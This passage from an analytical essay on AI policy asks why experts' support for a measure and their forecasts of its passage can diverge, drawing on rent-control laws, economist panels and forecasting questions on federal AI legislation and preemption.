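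Economists also seem to have read some questions more literally than the public did. Ninety-two percent of economists agreed that the 2009 stimulus had lowered unemployment, but only 53% agreed that its benefits exceeded its costs. Among the public, 46% agreed with the first statement and 43% with the second. An AI researcher could agree that a pause "would reduce risk" and still oppose one, so an answer about a policy's effect is poor evidence of support for it.

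### Rent control

Governments can adopt policies that most economists think are harmful, such as rent control. In 2012, about four in five economists on the same Chicago panel disagreed that limits on rent increases in cities such as New York and San Francisco had improved the amount and quality of affordable housing, and hardly any agreed. Oregon still adopted the first statewide cap on rent increases in 2019, and California passed one later that year.

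Democrats controlled the governorship and both legislative chambers in both states, so the veto players had similar policy preferences. Tenants also notice a rent increase immediately but don't see the flats that developers decide not to build. Organised interests are a weaker explanation for these laws, because landlords are well organised too.

But rent control doesn't pass everywhere. California voters rejected ballot measures to let cities expand it in 2018, 2020 and 2024, after landlords campaigned heavily against them. Most American states forbid their cities to adopt rent control, the kind of preemption AI companies have wanted from Congress. A forecaster who knew only that economists dislike rent control and tenants like it couldn't have predicted which states would adopt it.

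Rent control is also an incomplete precedent because the panel judged its effect on housing, not whether it should be law. Some economists may accept a smaller housing supply in return for protecting existing tenants. Nor did anyone ask the panel how likely the Oregon and California laws were to pass. Rent control therefore shows that a measure can become law despite expert scepticism, but not that experts expected it to.

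### Rival explanations

If a future survey found that 20% of AI policy specialists favoured federal preemption but their median forecast gave it a 60% chance of passing, the result would seem to fit the strong version of the claim. Readers should check for more ordinary explanations before attributing it to veto players or quiet politics.

Specialists may oppose one law and forecast the passage of another. If the support question describes a ban on all state AI laws, but the forecast question counts a law with any preemption at all, low support and high expected passage can both be accurate without any single measure being both unpopular with specialists and likely to pass. Definitions of passage vary a lot. Manifold's market on preemption uses a very loose one, and Karger and colleagues would count a "similar policy" if a panel of economists judged it similar enough. The RAND Forecasting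 Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates AI* was much stricter. It counted only laws that created binding requirements aimed specifically at AI, and it excluded executive orders and research funding. It also excluded the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent, because that act regulates content and not AI systems.

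Different time horizons could create the same illusion. People usually say whether they want a measure now, while a forecast might run to 2035. The LEAP panel's median estimate of the chance of a restricted release triples when the deadline moves from 2028 to 2034, even though no one's preferences have changed. A specialist might also oppose a rule today but expect to support it by the time it passes.

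The panel may be too small or too unusual to represent any wider group. About 20 people took part in the 2023 workshop that Metaculus ran with the Future of Life Institute, and on average only five or six answered each question. If five people give a bill chances of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%, the median is 20%, but it rises to 30% if the person who said 5% leaves early. Metaculus warned readers not to treat the forecasts as fully authoritative.

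Pessimism is harder to rule out. People who dread a measure may overestimate its chances, especially if they have spent a year fighting it. If so, opponents on a panel should give higher probabilities than supporters. The Manhattan Project figures don't fit this pattern. Half of the superforecasters opposed the project, compared with about a third of AI experts, but the superforecasters gave it a 5% chance and the AI experts 20%. This is only weak evidence, because the two groups differ greatly in forecasting skill. Comparing opponents and supporters within one group would be a better test.

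Finally, the forecasters may be bad at predicting which measures will pass. For modernised unemployment insurance, the median estimated chance of passage ranged from 1% among superforecasters to 15% among the public, and these can't all be good estimates. There is little evidence of how accurate forecasts about AI legislation have been. The final crowd forecast on RAND's question was 1%, and no such law passed before the deadline of 1 January 2026. But that was the last forecast before the question closed, when Congress had clearly run out of time. A forecast from twelve months earlier would be a fairer test.

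The specialists can consistently oppose a bill while wrongly expecting it to pass. But because they forecast poorly, their expectation gives no one else a reason to think the bill will pass.

### When experts do change the outcome

Experts can affect a bill's fate by changing its text. Suppose specialists expect some version of a bill to pass, but only 20% support the June draft. Over the summer they persuade the sponsors to rewrite the worst clauses. By autumn 65% support the bill, and it becomes law. A June survey would have been accurate on both support and passage, even though Congress never passed anything that most specialists opposed. Surveys therefore need to record which version of a bill people were judging.

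Something like this may have happened to the Great American AI Act, whose sponsors narrowed its preemption after AI safety groups opposed the draft. Others also objected, so the change can't be attributed to those groups alone.

Experts can also make a bill look respectable. Culpepper argues that quiet politics depends on politicians deferring to experts, and that this benefits companies because they often appoint the members of expert committees or supply them from their own management. Populist politicians who reject experts therefore take a valuable resource away from business. The overlap between experts and industry is especially large in AI, where many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them, so a bill credited to experts may have been written by an organised interest.

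Experts sometimes nearly have a veto. If the sixtieth senator, whose vote a bill needs, will support audits only when testing specialists call them workable, those specialists can stop the bill by declining to say so. Low expert support should then go with low expected passage. This is most likely for technical measures on which the pivotal legislator has no strong view and no lobby has supplied one. It is much less likely for data centres, because a county board member can form an opinion about noise without technical advice.

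### What would refute the theory

Preferences and forecasts can differ as a matter of logic, so no survey result could refute that claim. But evidence could refute the theory that vehicles, veto players and organised pressure determine whether a measure passes, and that expert opinion matters only through them.

To test this theory, researchers could take about forty specific AI bills, with fixed texts and deadlines, and ask the same specialists whether each should pass and how likely it is to pass. They would also record whether each bill had a must-pass bill to carry it, where the pivotal senators stood, and how much news coverage it received. The theory predicts that expert support will add little to predictions of which bills pass once researchers account for the other factors. If expert support predicts enactment better than the presence of a must-pass bill and the pivotal senators'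 positions do, experts matter far more than the theory allows.

The forecasts need checking against outcomes. Suppose specialists oppose twenty of the forty bills and give each of those a 30% chance of passing. About six should pass. If the forecasts were accurate and the bills' fates were independent, the probability of none passing would be 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. If none did pass, specialists would have overestimated the chances of bills they disliked. Twenty provisions attached to the same defence bill would be a much weaker test, because a single decision by its negotiators could defeat them all.

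Separately, the account of business influence would be doubtful if companies won as often on AI measures that got heavy news coverage as on those that got almost no public attention.
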